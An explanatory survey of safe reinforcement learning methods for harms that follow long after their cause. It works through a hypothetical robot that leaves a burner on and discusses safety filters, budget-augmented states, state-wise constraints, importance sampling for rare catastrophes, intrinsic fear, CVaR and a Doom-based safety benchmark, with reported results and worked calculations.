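### When the world model is wrong

A model trained on data without a certain kind of failure may never predict that failure. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses this by training several models and treating states where they disagree strongly as unsafe. However, models trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

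Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested a simulated car that suddenly travels 1.5 times as fast as in training. The models' disagreement stayed low until the car hit an obstacle. In another test, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Nakamura and colleagues' filter took over only after the vase had tilted too far to keep from falling.

Cao and Bansal measure the model's error by comparing each predicted state with the next observation. Larger recent errors widen the range of states the filter treats as possible, and the filter acts on the worst safety value in that range. When the car's speed changed, the error rose immediately, and the filter steered the car away in time. In tests on a real robot arm with deliberately outdated observations, the filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing method. Its extra caution also left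 more simulated tasks unfinished.

This correction works only if the model makes a detectable prediction error before harm becomes unavoidable. Suppose the burner robot's model predicts housework perfectly but leaves out that unattended burners cause fires. After step 40, its predictions stay correct until smoke or flames appear, when it is too late for the robot to prevent the fire.

### Planning in short stages

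A robot can also divide a long task into stages short enough for the model to handle. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, present ITES, a method in which a high-level policy chooses a subgoal about ten steps ahead and a low-level policy chooses the individual movements.

A cost model estimates whether each proposed subgoal is safe. While training the low-level policy, the algorithm also simulates a random number of steps towards the subgoal and evaluates the final state. Summing the costs of all the simulated states made training less stable and less safe, which Gorbov and colleagues attribute partly to accumulated prediction errors. A cost critic with a learned multiplier estimates the cost of each subgoal over the rest of the episode.

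The ITES experiments used two mazes with a four-legged robot and episodes of 500 steps, and a 100-step task in which an arm pushes an object to a target. The cost was 1 for each step in which the robot was too close to a wall or the object was in a hazardous zone. The table gives the success rate and the average cost. SafeDreamer also uses a world model, while PPO-Lagrangian and TD3-Lagrangian combine standard algorithms with a learned multiplier.

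| Task and budget | ITES | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian | TD3-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze, 25 | 88% / 15 | 0% / 13 | 20% / 41 | 13% / 133 |
| W-shaped maze, 200 | 35% / 183 | 0% / 216 | 0% / 105 | 0% / 129 |
| Pushing, 25 | 42% / 13 | 0% / 7 | 0% / 51 | 5% / 55 |

The average cost of ITES was within budget on all three tasks, but in the C-shaped maze it was 15.2 ± 17.3. If 17.3 is the standard deviation over the five training runs, at least one run must have exceeded the budget of 25, because five costs between 0 and 25 with an average of 15.2 can't vary that much.

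The large differences in success mainly reflect exploration. The mazes reward the robot for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal, so policies without subgoals tend to get stuck behind a wall. Some had low costs only because the robot stood still. Comparing ITES with a two-level method that used a multiplier but no imagination is a fairer test of foresight. In the C-shaped maze, the two had similar success rates, and ITES reduced cost violations by 42%.

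Gorbov and colleagues also tested a version that imagined ten steps ahead without subgoals on a Safety Gym navigation task. It had higher safety costs than ITES, and they couldn't extend its horizon because the world model's predictions would diverge.

Subgoals could also help with delayed harm by putting fewer decisions between a mistake and its consequence. If the burner robot chose a subgoal every ten steps, the fire would come 30 high-level decisions after the mistake instead of 300 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, the fire's cost would keep 74% of its weight instead of 5%. The high-level cost critic would still have to learn from recorded fires, because imagining ten steps ahead from step 40 never reaches a fire. The ITES experiments didn't test this, since every cost fell on the same step as the unsafe position.

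## Does it help to change the constraint or the state instead of the penalty?

Even an accurate critic or world model is limited by what the robot observes and what its constraint requires, so some remedies change the state or the constraint instead. One can expand the state to include the remaining safety budget, the lingering effects of earlier actions, or a learned estimate of how near harm is. One can also replace the limit on average cost with a separate limit for every state.

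### The remaining budget as part of the state

An ordinary policy can't tell whether an episode has already used up its budget, because the state doesn't include past costs. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d and changes after every step:

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t)/γ_c

Here c_t is the cost at step t and γ_c is the discount factor for costs. Dividing by γ_c rescales the budget so that later costs can be subtracted without discounting. While z is at least zero, the agent receives its normal reward. Once z is negative, it receives −n on every remaining step, where n is a large constant. The altered task needs no multiplier, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it. As n approaches infinity, the best policy stays within the budget in practically every episode, not just on average.

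The policy can then respond to costs already incurred. If a robot is allowed to touch hazards on up to 25 steps, it can take a shortcut after two contacts and slow down after 24. On a pendulum task, three algorithms modified in this way stayed within the budget in every test episode, while versions with a multiplier sometimes exceeded it. When Sootla and colleagues removed z but kept the penalty on a double pendulum task, the policy became overcautious, left part of its budget unused and performed much worse.

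In the burner example, z doesn't help predict the fire. With γ_c = 1, as in the experiments, and d = 0.01, z stays at 0.01 until the fire whether the burner is on or off, then drops to −0.99. The penalty n can be small because it applies to each of the last 160 steps. Discounted back to step 40 with γ = 0.99, those steps have a total weight of 3.9, so n = 1.3 outweighs the shortcut. In the rare version, n must be about 1,300. Sootla and colleagues found that raising n from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but some returned at values of 10,000 and above, probably for numerical reasons. In both versions of the example, the critic still has to propagate the penalty back 300 steps.

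Discounting the costs would make matters worse. With γ_c = 0.99, a budget of 0.05 grows to 1.5 by step 340, so z stays positive after the fire and the agent never receives the penalty.

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) found signs of this weakness when they compared Sauté RL with CPO, an algorithm that restricts each policy update so that the estimated cost stays within budget. In a task where a robot hand had to turn a pen, Sauté RL dropped the pen 9,100 times during training and CPO dropped it 6,667 times. In a driving task, Sauté RL's total cost was almost four times as high as CPO's. But Sauté RL had the lower cost in two navigation tasks, where the budget allowed ten unsafe steps and ran down gradually. Mani and colleagues suggest that the remaining budget is uninformative in the pen and driving tasks because it doesn't change until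 the first violation.

In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) object that a flat penalty of −n is the same for a tiny overrun as for a huge one. They keep z in the state but limit the expected amount by which an episode's cost exceeds the budget. Their method clearly outperformed every competitor on all 16 navigation tasks. However, this limit changes little for a single harm. A fire has a cost of 1, so with a budget b below 1 the expected excess is (1 − b) times the probability of a fire, and the constraint again limits only how often fires happen.

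In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) combine the budget with a forecast of future cost. From recorded data, they learn Q*(s, a), the lowest expected future cost that any policy could achieve after taking action a in state s. The agent may take an action only if this cost fits within the remaining budget δ. In the version of the burner example where the cost is certain, leaving the burner on has a minimum undiscounted cost of 1, so an agent with a budget of 0.01 cannot leave it on at step 40.

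Simply subtracting costs from the budget doesn't work when outcomes are random. Suppose the budget is 0.002 in the rare version, and chance decides at step 41 whether a fire will follow. Leaving the burner on has an expected cost of 0.001, so the agent may do it. But in the unlucky case, the minimum future cost jumps to 1 and no action fits within the budget. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore update the budget by a different rule:

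δ′ = V*(s′) + (δ − Q*(s, a))/γ

V*(s′) is the lowest expected future cost from the next state. Ignoring discounting, the new budget is 1.001 in the unlucky case and 0.001 otherwise, so the average is still 0.002. The rule keeps the expected cost within the original budget, but it no longer limits the cost of any particular episode.

Brahmanage and Kumar tested the method on 38 tasks in three groups, where its average cost was 57%, 67% and 81% of the budget. Only one of the four main competitors also stayed within budget on average in all three groups, and it earned less reward in each. The forecast doesn't depend on the reward or on changes in the policy being trained. But it comes from a cost critic that learns one step at a time, so the delay is now a problem for this critic.

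### Making the lingering effect visible

The calculations so far assumed that the state shows whether the burner is lit, but a camera image from another room doesn't show this. Suppose the robot leaves the burner on in half its episodes, and its state consists of the current image and the step number. Once the robot has left the kitchen, the images are the same whether the burner is on or off, so a critic trained step by step predicts an undiscounted cost of 0.5 either way. It therefore predicts the same cost at step 40 for leaving the burner on as for turning it off, no matter how many fires the robot has caused.

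Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, add such lingering effects to the state. One of their examples is underfloor heating, which keeps warming a room after the controller has moved on to other decisions. They call a problem of this kind a multi-timescale intervention Markov decision process, or MTI-MDP. In the main version, the lingering effect z follows the rule:

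z_{t+1} = ρz_t + Bη_t

Here η_t is the strength of the action, B is a scaling factor, and ρ is the share of the effect that persists from one step to the next. Mguni and colleagues prove that the enlarged state contains everything relevant about the past if the physical state, z and the current action determine the probabilities of what happens next.

For the burner, z would be 1 while it is lit and 0 while it is off, with no decay. The correct prediction after step 40 is then 1 if the burner is lit and 0 if it is off, instead of 0.5 in both cases. Adding z can also speed up learning. With a learning rate of 0.1, a critic with a separate value for every step needs about 3,000 fires to learn half of the cost at step 40. If one value covers all states with a lit burner, each fire moves that value a tenth of the remaining way towards 1, so seven fires are enough. A neural network shares some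 weights between these states, so it could need any number of fires between these two.

The designer has to know which effects can linger and either measure them or supply a rule for how they grow and fade. This takes less knowledge than designing a direct penalty for leaving the burner on. A designer could include the status of every appliance in the state and let the critic learn which ones matter, but the critic couldn't learn about a cause missing from the state. If the fire depends on how long the burner has been lit, the state also needs a timer.

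*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) automates part of this bookkeeping. The designer writes a rule in temporal logic, such as "never leave the kitchen while a burner is lit", and an algorithm turns it into a monitor whose memory becomes part of the state. Once the agent breaks a safety rule, it receives a fixed penalty or no reward for the rest of the episode. This would move the start of the burner penalty to step 40, but the designer would have to know the rule and provide a function that detects a lit burner.

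Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to show the agent z without changing anything else. In a simulation of insulin treatment, hiding z reduced the patient's time in the healthy blood sugar range from 91.0% to 88.8% in a single training run, but the agent could still see the last 12 insulin readings, which reveal much of z. In an inventory task, where the lingering effect was outstanding orders, an agent that held each decision for three steps met 62.6% of demand when it couldn't see these orders and 99.3% when it could. Showing the agent the lingering effect didn't help in a simulation of a running robot.

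The main insulin result is little evidence of whether seeing z helps, because both policies compared could see it. Mguni and colleagues' method kept blood sugar in range 90.9% of the time, compared with 64.7% for a standard policy, because it made separate decisions about whether to intervene and what dose to give. The delays tested were also short. Orders took at most ten periods to arrive at each stage, and the most persistent effect in the robot tests lost half its strength in 34 steps.

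### A learned estimate of how near harm is

Mani and colleagues try to get useful safety information without asking the designer for it. After each episode, their algorithm labels every state with the number of steps until the next unsafe state, up to a fixed horizon. A neural network, the steps-to-cost model, learns to predict the probability that this number falls in each four-step bin. The algorithm adds these probabilities to the state and leaves the rewards and the constraint unchanged.

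The aim is to keep early penalties from teaching an agent to avoid everything. In a small island grid, an agent that saw only the map learned to move back and forth between a few squares to avoid the water. When the researchers also gave it the distance to the nearest water, it learned to reach its goal. In the main experiments, agents had to learn this kind of information themselves. The table shows results for CPO, averaged over five runs.

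| Task and measure | CPO | CPO with safety representation |
|---|---|---|
| Pen: return | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| Pen: drops during training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Driving: success rate | 9% | 47% |
| Driving: total cost during training | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| Navigation to a goal: return | 6.3 | 11.6 |
| Navigation to a goal: cost per 100 steps | 1.61 | 1.49 |

Total cost in navigation fell by only about 7%, although Mani and colleagues report a 20% reduction. Their figure matches the reduction in cost above the limit, which is 1 per 100 steps if an episode lasts 1,000 steps. The representation helped more in a harder version of the task, where camera images replaced the robot's distance sensors. There it raised the return from 2.5 to 8.1.

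The horizon was 80 steps for navigation and 40 for the other tasks. With a horizon of 80, the burner robot would get no warning until step 260, which is 220 steps too late. Mani and colleagues acknowledge that the first states on a long single track to danger would look safe, but they consider such cases unusual. In the driving task, a horizon longer than about 50 steps brought no further benefit, but collisions there usually follow soon after a mistake.

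A horizon of 300 steps might help with the burner. Labels are assigned backwards from the harm, so a single fire would label all the earlier states at once, without a chain of corrections to the critic. The model would still need to observe whether the burner is lit. In the rare version, even a perfect model would assign a fire a probability of only 0.001, and the policy would have to learn to act on that small probability.

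### A separate constraint for every state

A limit on average cost lets an agent offset recklessness in some situations with caution in others. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits F(s), the discounted future cost from state s under the current policy. In the paper's theory, F(s) must be zero for every possible starting state, so the agent is never allowed to cause harm. In its experiments, F(s) can be as high as d = 0.1.

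Each constraint needs its own multiplier, and a continuous task has infinitely many states. An earlier method therefore trained a neural network, called a multiplier network, to take a state and output its multiplier λ(s). Training increases λ(s) where F(s) exceeds d.

A single multiplier already lags behind the policy and overshoots. A network can amplify these swings because an update for one state also affects others. With a learning rate of α, an update based on state s changes the multiplier in state s′ by about:

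α(F(s) − d) ∇λ(s)·∇λ(s′)

The gradients measure how the two outputs respond to changes in the weights. If s′ is s, the product is the squared length of the gradient. This differs between states, so the designer no longer controls the size of the step. If the two states look similar, their gradients are probably similar. Raising the penalty for a kitchen with a lit burner then also raises it for a nearly identical kitchen with the burner off, and the policy becomes too cautious there. The network can also lose the penalty it learned for a hazard once the policy has learned to avoid that hazard.

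Zhang and colleagues' remedy, ALaM, has two parts. It adds a penalty of (ρ/2)F(s)² to the policy's objective, which responds to a violation before the multiplier has caught up. (This formula is for the strict limit of zero.) It also trains the multiplier network towards an explicit target:

max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

Every 200 policy steps, the network takes five small steps towards this target. If violations remain large, ρ grows by 1%, up to a maximum of 5. Wherever the target is positive, it differs from the current output by ρF(s), so the first of the five steps changes the weights in the same direction as the earlier method. If the target stays fixed during the five steps, the later ones can correct outputs that moved too far or too little.

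On eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, ALaM achieved the best overall balance of return and cost. The earlier multiplier network oscillated strongly. PID control and a single multiplier with a quadratic penalty each reduced the oscillation but often lowered return. Oscillations increased again when Zhang and colleagues kept the quadratic penalty but restored the network's earlier update rule. Around obstacles, ALaM's multipliers rose with the robot's speed, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more room to brake.

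Their convergence proof assumes that the network can represent the multipliers exactly, and that return is concave and cost is convex in the policy, which isn't generally true of neural policies. The experiments used hazards and speed limits with immediate costs.

With the experimental settings, ALaM would allow the burner fire. At γ = 0.99, the predicted cost at step 41 is about 0.05, which is below the limit of 0.1. It exceeds the limit only from step 111, when the robot can no longer prevent the fire. The target for λ then keeps rising whatever the policy does, and the network may also raise the penalty in similar but harmless states. A limit of zero would forbid leaving the burner on even in the rare version, but it would also count unavoidable risks, such as scalding, and every small positive error in the cost critic as violations.

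### Which change helps with a harm 300 steps away?

Making the burner visible helps most. In the version of the example where the outcome is certain, it could cut the number of fires needed for learning from thousands to a handful, and if the burner stays hidden, a step-by-step critic might never find the cause. A steps-to-cost model with a 300-step horizon could learn about as quickly as a critic with the burner visible, but only if the burner is visible to it too. Putting the remaining budget in the state doesn't shorten the delay, and a multiplier network changes the weight of a predicted harm without improving the prediction.

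None of the four changes makes fires more frequent, so in the rare version the robot still has very few fires to learn from.

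## Can rare catastrophes be made frequent enough to learn from?

A robot that always leaves the burner on in a real kitchen causes about one fire in 1,000 episodes. A programmer can make fires more frequent in a simulator. The simulated data then exaggerate the risk, but the programmer knows by how much and can correct for it.

### One fire in ten episodes

This correction is the idea behind importance sampling. Suppose a fire starts only if a draught blows a towel onto the lit burner, which happens in 1 of 1,000 episodes, and the programmer raises that to 1 in 10. Each simulated fire then gets a weight equal to its true probability divided by its simulated probability, 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. In 900 episodes there are about 90 fires, so the estimated risk is 90 × 0.01/900 = 0.001, which matches the true probability.

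Importance sampling reduces the variance of the risk estimate. In ordinary simulation, an episode contributes 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, so the variance per episode is 0.001 − 0.001² = 0.000999. With importance sampling, an episode contributes 0.01 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the variance is 0.1 × 0.01² − 0.001² = 0.000009. This is 111 times smaller, so estimating the risk with a relative standard error of 10% takes 900 episodes instead of 99,900.

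The ideal simulator would produce a fire in every episode and give each one a weight of 0.001, so its estimate of the fire rate would have zero variance. But setting that weight requires knowing the true fire rate, which the simulation is meant to estimate.

### Weights multiply over long episodes

If the simulator changes the odds at many steps, an episode's weight is the product of one ratio per step. Suppose a cat whose movements are irrelevant turns left or right with equal probability at every step, and the simulator also changes these odds so that it turns left 60% of the time. Each step then multiplies the weight by 0.5/0.6 or 0.5/0.4. The product still averages 1, so the estimate is right on average, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of 0.5²/0.6 + 0.5²/0.4, about 1.042, per step.

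| Steps with altered odds for the cat | Variance compared with ordinary simulation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 times |
| 10 | 0.014 times |
| 100 | 0.59 times |
| 300 | 2,100 times |

After 300 steps, importance sampling is far worse than not using it. In a typical episode, the part of the importance weight that comes from the cat is about 0.002, and a few enormous weights bring the average up to 1, so most estimates of the risk are too low.

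Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts. If p is the true probability, N the number of episodes and r the share of simulated episodes with the event, the variance is:

(p²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

The first part is large when the event is still rare in the simulation. D measures how much the weights vary among episodes where the event occurs. It is zero if the simulator changes only the draught, and about 208,000 with 300 steps of the cat.

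D can also be large because the simulator produces too few events from one cause. Suppose draughts cause half of all fires and overheated fat causes the other half, and the simulator raises draught fires to 1 in 10 episodes but makes fat fires a hundred times rarer. If each estimate uses 900 episodes, over 99% of estimates would include no fat fire and would be about half the true risk. They would also be close to one another, which makes the error hard to notice. The remaining estimates would be more than a hundred times too high.

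*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a common safeguard, mixing the altered odds with the original ones to limit the largest possible weight. If one episode in ten used the original odds, no weight could exceed 10. The huge overestimates would disappear, but about 95% of estimates would still miss the fat fires.

### Learning which odds to change

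In a complicated simulator, nobody knows in advance which chance events matter, so we have to search for a good sampling distribution. Rose, Mair and Garrahan (2020) show in *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling* that this search is a form of reinforcement learning.

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Accelerated Policy Evaluation (APE), which treats chance as an opponent of the agent. APE learns the probability of a catastrophe from each state, then makes chance events more likely in proportion to how much they raise that probability. If a draught makes a fire 100 times as likely, APE makes the draught 100 times as likely. Each update of the learned probability uses the weight of a single step, so APE avoids the long product of weights. The drawback is that information about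 the catastrophe travels back step by step, as in an ordinary critic.

In a small grid world where the agent failed in about 0.4% of episodes, APE needed 552 episodes, while ordinary simulation needed 19,306. In a harder test, a car turned left across the path of another, with a collision probability of 1.7 in a million. APE learned to produce collisions in 75% of its episodes and settled on an estimate after about 1,000 episodes. Ordinary simulation would need 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one collision. But APE's estimates averaged 2.8 in a million, with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million over five runs, so they gave little more than the order of magnitude. The episodes were only about three steps long.

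*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* trains a network to choose disturbances for each state, using weights multiplied over the episode. Training starts with a lenient definition of failure and tightens it as failures become more common. In the test, a controller had to keep a pendulum upright for 20 steps, with a failure probability of about 2 in 100,000. With 50,000 simulated episodes, the best versions had an average error of about 10%, compared with about 100% for ordinary simulation. By the usual formula, ordinary simulation would need roughly 5 million episodes for a standard error of 10%.

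The pendulum could fall to the left or to the right. With continuous disturbances, a single network tended to find falls to only one side. Its estimates were 51% too low and varied very little, as in the example of the neglected fat fires. Using two networks reduced the average error to 10%. Early trials that required choosing many disturbances at once failed.

Yang and colleagues extend the idea to language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their method trains a copy of the model until the rare output becomes common, with a penalty for choosing tokens too differently from the original. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the copy. With 128 samples per estimate from a small model, 95% of estimates for such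 events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

The main test event was the appearance of a chosen token in a text of at most 50 tokens, so the token's probability was an obvious signal to guide the search. For a failure such as an agent deleting important data, researchers would have to find a substitute signal, such as the probability of a delete command. A signal that ignores some routes to the failure would cause the same kind of underestimate as with the pendulum.

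### Measuring a risk and lowering it

All these methods estimate the risk of a fixed policy. *Safe Start* (2026) points out that established research on rare-event simulation does not involve optimising a decision. Training does involve this, so the policy changes while the simulator is still learning how to make it fail. Xu and colleagues left training to future work.

Importance sampling could still help a learned multiplier considerably. In the rare burner example, it took about 4,000 episodes for a careless robot's excess over the budget to match the noise. If sampling makes fires occur in one episode in ten, 36 episodes are enough. Almost every batch of 100 then contains some fires for the cost critic to learn from, although each fire still comes 300 steps after its cause.

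*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted risk to choose training data. A model learns from successes and failures which situations are dangerous, and the robot then practises those more often. Resampling the data roughly restores the original frequencies of these situations. In most experiments, the retrained policy takes over only in situations the model rates as risky, because practising mainly on failures can weaken ordinary behaviour.

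For a simulated four-legged robot on rough ground, this reduced the failure rate from 3.58 to 1.47 per 10,000. Retraining on randomly chosen terrain got the rate no lower than 3.57. Part of the gain came from changing the risk level at which the retrained policy took over; before that change, the rate was 2.43. In a test on a real arm, the weighted failure rate fell from 11.2% to 3.7%, but because the weights were unequal, 50 trials gave only as much information as about 12 equally weighted ones.

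Self-driving research has similarly moved from testing to training. Michigan Engineering (2023) reported that virtual cars trained to create dangerous situations could make testing thousands of times faster. In later work by some of the same researchers, training on near-misses as well as crashes improved safety by up to 90%, according to Michigan Engineering (2026).

### Intrinsic fear

An agent can also make better use of the few catastrophes it has already caused. Intrinsic fear, Lipton and colleagues' remedy for forgetting, stores the last k states before each catastrophe in a danger memory. It stores other states in a safe memory once k further steps have passed without a catastrophe.

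A second network, the fear model F, learns to tell the two kinds of state apart. Half of each training batch comes from the danger memory, however rare catastrophes have become. The Q-network then trains towards:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − f × F(s′)

The first two terms are the usual target, the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The last term subtracts a penalty, which is a constant f times the fear model's output (between 0 and 1) for the next state. The penalty therefore applies before the catastrophe, on every step that looks dangerous. Lipton and colleagues increase f gradually because applying a large value from the start made training less stable.

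They first tested this on the toy problem where ordinary agents had kept failing. The player earns more reward the higher it stands on a hill but dies if it steps off the edge. With k = 5, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 episodes. Replaying catastrophes more often, without a fear model, didn't help.

In three Atari games, each lost life counted as a catastrophe, and k was again 5. Intrinsic fear increased the score in all three. It also reduced deaths in Asteroids. In Seaquest the death rate stayed about the same, so the higher score is evidence of better play but not of greater safety. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the ordinary agent never scored within the time limit, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly.

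The window length k matters most when harm is delayed. When balancing a pole on a cart, some agents with a short window survived for millions of steps, but others failed repeatedly. The fear models of those that failed gave a warning only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore used k = 20.

For the burner, k = 5 would label only the last few states before the fire as dangerous. The states from step 41 to about step 334 would go into the safe memory, although the burner was lit throughout. If smoke appears before the flames, the fear model could learn to respond to the smoke and not to the burner. The risk model for He and colleagues' four-legged robot has a similar limitation, because it also learns from labels on the last steps before a failure.

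With k = 300, intrinsic fear might work well even in the rare version. Nearly every state in the danger memory would show a lit burner. Because each batch is half danger states and half safe states, the fear model would score such a state at least 0.5, although its true risk is 0.001. With f = 0.5, as in the Atari games, the discounted penalties would add up to about 25, far more than the 4.9 the shortcut is worth. But after a single fire, the fear model would also penalise anything else unusual about that episode.

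A wide window also weakens the guarantee. Lipton and colleagues prove that an accurate fear model lowers the average reward per step by at most fε, where ε is how often the best policy visits danger states. With f = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005. If ordinary housework often comes within 300 steps of a possible fire, ε could be close to 1, and the bound would rise to nearly half the maximum reward.

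### Training on the worst few per cent

Another approach gives rare disasters more influence by changing what the agent maximises. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 1% level is the average return over the worst 1% of episodes. Suppose a fire subtracts K from the return, the shortcut adds 5, and episodes are otherwise alike. A robot that maximises its average return will avoid the shortcut only if K exceeds 5,000. If it maximises CVaR instead, K only has to exceed 50, because fires make up a tenth of the worst 1% of episodes.

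CVaR gives fires more weight but doesn't make them more frequent. The usual method runs a batch of episodes and keeps only the worst 1%, so a batch of 1,000 leaves ten to learn from, of which one on average contains a fire. The update weights each of the ten by how far its return is below the best of them. If all episodes without a fire have the same return, only the fire contributes to the update, and the agent learns nothing from a batch without one. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that researchers often overlook such vanishing gradients because they assume returns vary continuously.

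Discarding good episodes can also hide progress. When a new strategy succeeds, its episodes drop out of the worst 1% and stop influencing training, a problem that *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls blindness to success. Its algorithm starts by learning from all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst ones. It also samples risky conditions more often, which again requires importance sampling and control over those conditions.

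*Return Capping* (2025) keeps every episode but lowers any return above a cap to the cap. With a cap of 50, returns of 10, 50, 60 and 100 become 10, 50, 50 and 50. The agent gains nothing from improving its best episodes but can still learn from them. The best policy is the same as for CVaR if the cap equals the return that separates the worst 1% of that policy's episodes from the rest. The right cap therefore depends on a policy the agent hasn't found yet.

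Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the large losses in the data and extrapolates to larger ones. They used it to train policies that protect a financial position against market movements. At every training sample size tested, these policies lost less in extreme scenarios than policies trained on the observed worst cases alone. Market losses come in all sizes, so moderate losses help estimate severe ones, but in a kitchen where nothing burns for 999 episodes, there are no losses to fit a curve to.

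CVaR training can increase the number of catastrophes. In a simulation of computer network defence, *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) reports catastrophes in 9% of episodes with CVaR training and 1.5% with an ordinary baseline. The paper attributes this to training that was too short to produce the variety of episodes CVaR needs. A version with a learned multiplier had no catastrophes, but its average return was lower.

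### A catastrophe nobody has recorded

Each of these methods needs a simulator that can produce the catastrophe, a recorded example of it, or a good guess at what it looks like. Learning the simulator from ordinary data doesn't remove this requirement. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators trained on 10,000 recorded steps of a walking robot that included no falls. Policies trained in some of these learned simulators fell in at most 0.2% of the episodes generated by those simulators, but in all 80 test episodes in a physics simulator.

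Importance sampling can't correct an error of this kind, because it can only raise the probability of events that the simulator can produce. For the burner, somebody would have to add fires to the simulator, either directly or through a general model of heat and flammable materials. A programmer who adds them directly already knows their cause and could penalise it instead. The general model would be more useful, because it could reveal dangers the programmer hadn't thought of.

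## What have tests on long visual tasks shown?

The burner robot's camera shows the stove only while the robot is in the kitchen. When the fire starts 300 steps later, the robot may be in another room, with no trace of the cause in its recent images. Several research groups have tested agents that act from images on long tasks, with episodes of up to 2,100 steps, but in nearly all of these tests the harm follows within a few steps of the action that causes it.

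### When the cause is out of view

A task is partially observed if the agent's input leaves out part of the state. The critic then needs a memory as well as a long horizon, and the usual solution is a recurrent network.

The network has to learn during training what to remember, which is harder when the harm comes long after its cause. To save computation, most training programs cut experience into segments, and an error adjusts only how the network remembers images from the same segment. With segments of 32 steps, the network can learn from the fire at step 340 to remember something it saw at step 320, but not the burner it saw at step 40. It may still remember the burner by chance, or because doing so helps with something sooner.

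Full-episode totals can compensate for a missing memory, because the robot can still see the burner at step 40, when it makes its choice. As in the earlier example, if the robot leaves the burner on half the time, a critic without memory predicts a cost of 0.5 from all the other rooms. At step 340, this prediction is 0.5 too low if a fire starts and 0.5 too high if none does. The two errors differ by 1, the full cost of the fire. With a trace parameter κ of 1, the whole difference counts towards the choice at step 40, along with the usual Monte Carlo noise, but with the common value of 0.95, only about 0.0000002 of it does.

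### Six tasks in Doom

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents a benchmark of six tasks built on the first-person shooter Doom, each with three levels of difficulty. An episode lasts 2,100 game steps, or one minute of play. The agent repeats each action for four game steps, so it makes at most 525 decisions per episode. It acts from first-person images and uses a recurrent network for memory.

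The tasks have different safety costs:

- In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items, and each harmful item it picks up costs 1.
- In Armament Burden, it delivers weapons and incurs a cost for carrying too much.
- In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at moving enemies, and each bystander it kills costs 1.
- In Precipice Plunge, it climbs down a cave, and the cost is the health it loses in falls.
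- In Volcanic Venture, it collects items and loses health, at a cost of 1 per step, while standing on lava.
- In Detonator's Dilemma, it shoots explosive barrels and incurs a cost for killing bystanders or injuring itself.

Most of these costs come on the same step as the unsafe action or moments later. In Collateral Damage, a rocket flying at Doom's standard speed of 20 distance units per game step would take 13 to 37 game steps, or about three to nine decisions, to cover the distances in the task.

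The table shows the average reward and cost at the easiest level for five of the tasks. All four methods use PPO. The fixed-penalty method subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight of 1. The budgets appear to be 50 for Armament Burden and Precipice Plunge and 5 for the other three tasks, because the two methods with multipliers kept costs close to those values.

| Task | No penalty: reward / cost | Fixed penalty: reward / cost | Learned multiplier: reward / cost | PID control: reward / cost |
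|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 9.7 / 109.3 | 5.5 / 3.7 | 7.5 / 52.4 | 9.0 / 49.8 |
| Remedy Rush | 50.8 / 52.4 | 28.2 / 6.8 | 36.4 / 5.3 | 38.2 / 4.9 |
| Collateral Damage | 78.6 / 41.1 | 68.7 / 24.0 | 29.1 / 5.6 | 43.3 / 5.0 |
| Precipice Plunge | 243.4 / 475.6 | 237.7 / 0.7 | 147.2 / 45.0 | 231.5 / 43.9 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 29.7 / 14.3 | 27.6 / 8.5 | 21.5 / 5.6 | 26.5 / 5.3 |

The same fixed penalty was far too weak in Collateral Damage, where the cost was almost five times the apparent budget, but stricter than necessary in Armament Burden. In Precipice Plunge, it worked better than either multiplier. At the hardest level, the penalty made the agent almost completely passive in Armament Burden and Remedy Rush, but left a cost of 19.8 in Detonator's Dilemma. At the easiest level, PID control achieved higher reward than the ordinary multiplier on all six tasks, with costs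 close to the budget.

Tomilin and colleagues also varied the weight of the fixed penalty. In Precipice Plunge, the cost was 399 with a weight of 0.5 and 2.3 with a weight of 1. The benchmark's formulas may explain this sharp drop. The first 96 units of a fall do no damage, and each further unit adds 0.05 to the reward and 0.1 to the cost. These cancel at a weight of 0.5, so at any higher weight each unit beyond the first 96 lowers the penalized reward. The burner shortcut has a similar threshold at a weight of 5.

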